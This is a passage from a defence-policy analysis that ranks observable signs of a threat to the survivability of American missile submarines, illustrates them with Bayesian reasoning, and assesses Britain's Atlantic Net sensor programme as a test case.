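The ranking depends mainly on how often ordinary modernisation would produce the same sign. The last column shows how reassured an outsider should be if the sign has not appeared by 2036.

| Rank | Sign | Evidence of a threat if it appears | Reassurance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass sensor orders, with ships to lay and repair them | Strong | Considerable |
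| 2 | Repeated detection at sea | Strong | Little, since navies would hide success |
| 3 | Escorts or bastions for boats that now patrol alone | Fairly strong | Little, since the owner may not know |
| 4 | Drones that trail submarines for weeks | Moderate | Some |
| 5 | Quiet communication over long distances | Moderate | Some |
| 6 | Crash decoy programme | Moderate | Little |
| 7 | Algorithms that work in unfamiliar seas | Weak | Some |
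| 8 | Changed patrol areas or alert rates | Weak | Little |
| 9 | Frequent satellite coverage | Weak | Little |
| 10 | Proposals to limit submarine hunting | Weak | Little |

Sensor orders come first because their absence would be stronger evidence against a threat than the absence of public sea trials. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is on course to threaten every American missile submarine. Suppose outsiders would see mass orders 70% of the time if it were, and 3% of the time if it were not. Seeing the orders would raise the 5% to about 55%, and not seeing them would lower it to 1.6%. If the corresponding figures for public sea trials were 20% and 1%, seeing trials would raise the 5% to 51%, but not seeing them would lower it only to about 4%.

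These increases should not be multiplied together when several signs appear at once. A country that orders thousands of sensors will also order ships to lay them, so the ships add little new evidence. The absence of orders is not evidence against a breakthrough that needs only software and existing sensors.

The signs listed here can also be used to check forecasts that give a date. In the article published by City St George's, Stupples expects ships, aircraft and drone ships to triangulate submarines in real time by the 2030s. If that forecast holds for the open ocean, large orders for the necessary equipment should be visible by about 2030.

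Faster research would shorten the warning from technical signs more than the warning from industrial ones. If undersea sensing advanced ten times as fast, as in OpenAI's scenario, the time between a successful trial and a usable sensor could shrink from ten years to one. Carrying thousands of sensors out to sea by ship would still take just as long, unless automation sped that up as well.

### Atlantic Net as a test case

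Atlantic Net, the first phase of a larger British programme called Atlantic Bastion, looks alarming at first because of its name and its short schedule. The defence minister, Luke Pollard, says it will go from concept to service in two years, about half the usual time (Allison).

Despite the programme's name, Atlantic Net would match the third sign in the ranking only if British boats began to spend their patrols inside its coverage. The Navy chose from 26 suitable proposals instead of designing everything itself, and is hiring the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity to help develop and run the network. This explains how quickly the network is being developed more simply than a crash programme would.

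Atlantic Net does not meet the industrial thresholds either. Its £90 million budget is far too small for an ocean-wide network, and Schuler reports that the work will support nearly 200 jobs at Ocean Infinity and its immediate suppliers. Pollard and the head of the Navy announced the network's purpose and starting date, but not its detection range or false-alarm rate. Britain already worries about Russian submarines and threats to undersea cables, so it would have good reason to build the network even if missile submarines stayed hidden.

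Atlantic Net should therefore hardly change estimates of whether the open ocean will become transparent. Later phases could matter more, because they would add the Navy's own surface drone, the Type 92, and its underwater drone, the Type 93. An order for thousands of Type 93s would be a much stronger sign, as would a published trial in which they found and followed a British missile submarine on patrol.
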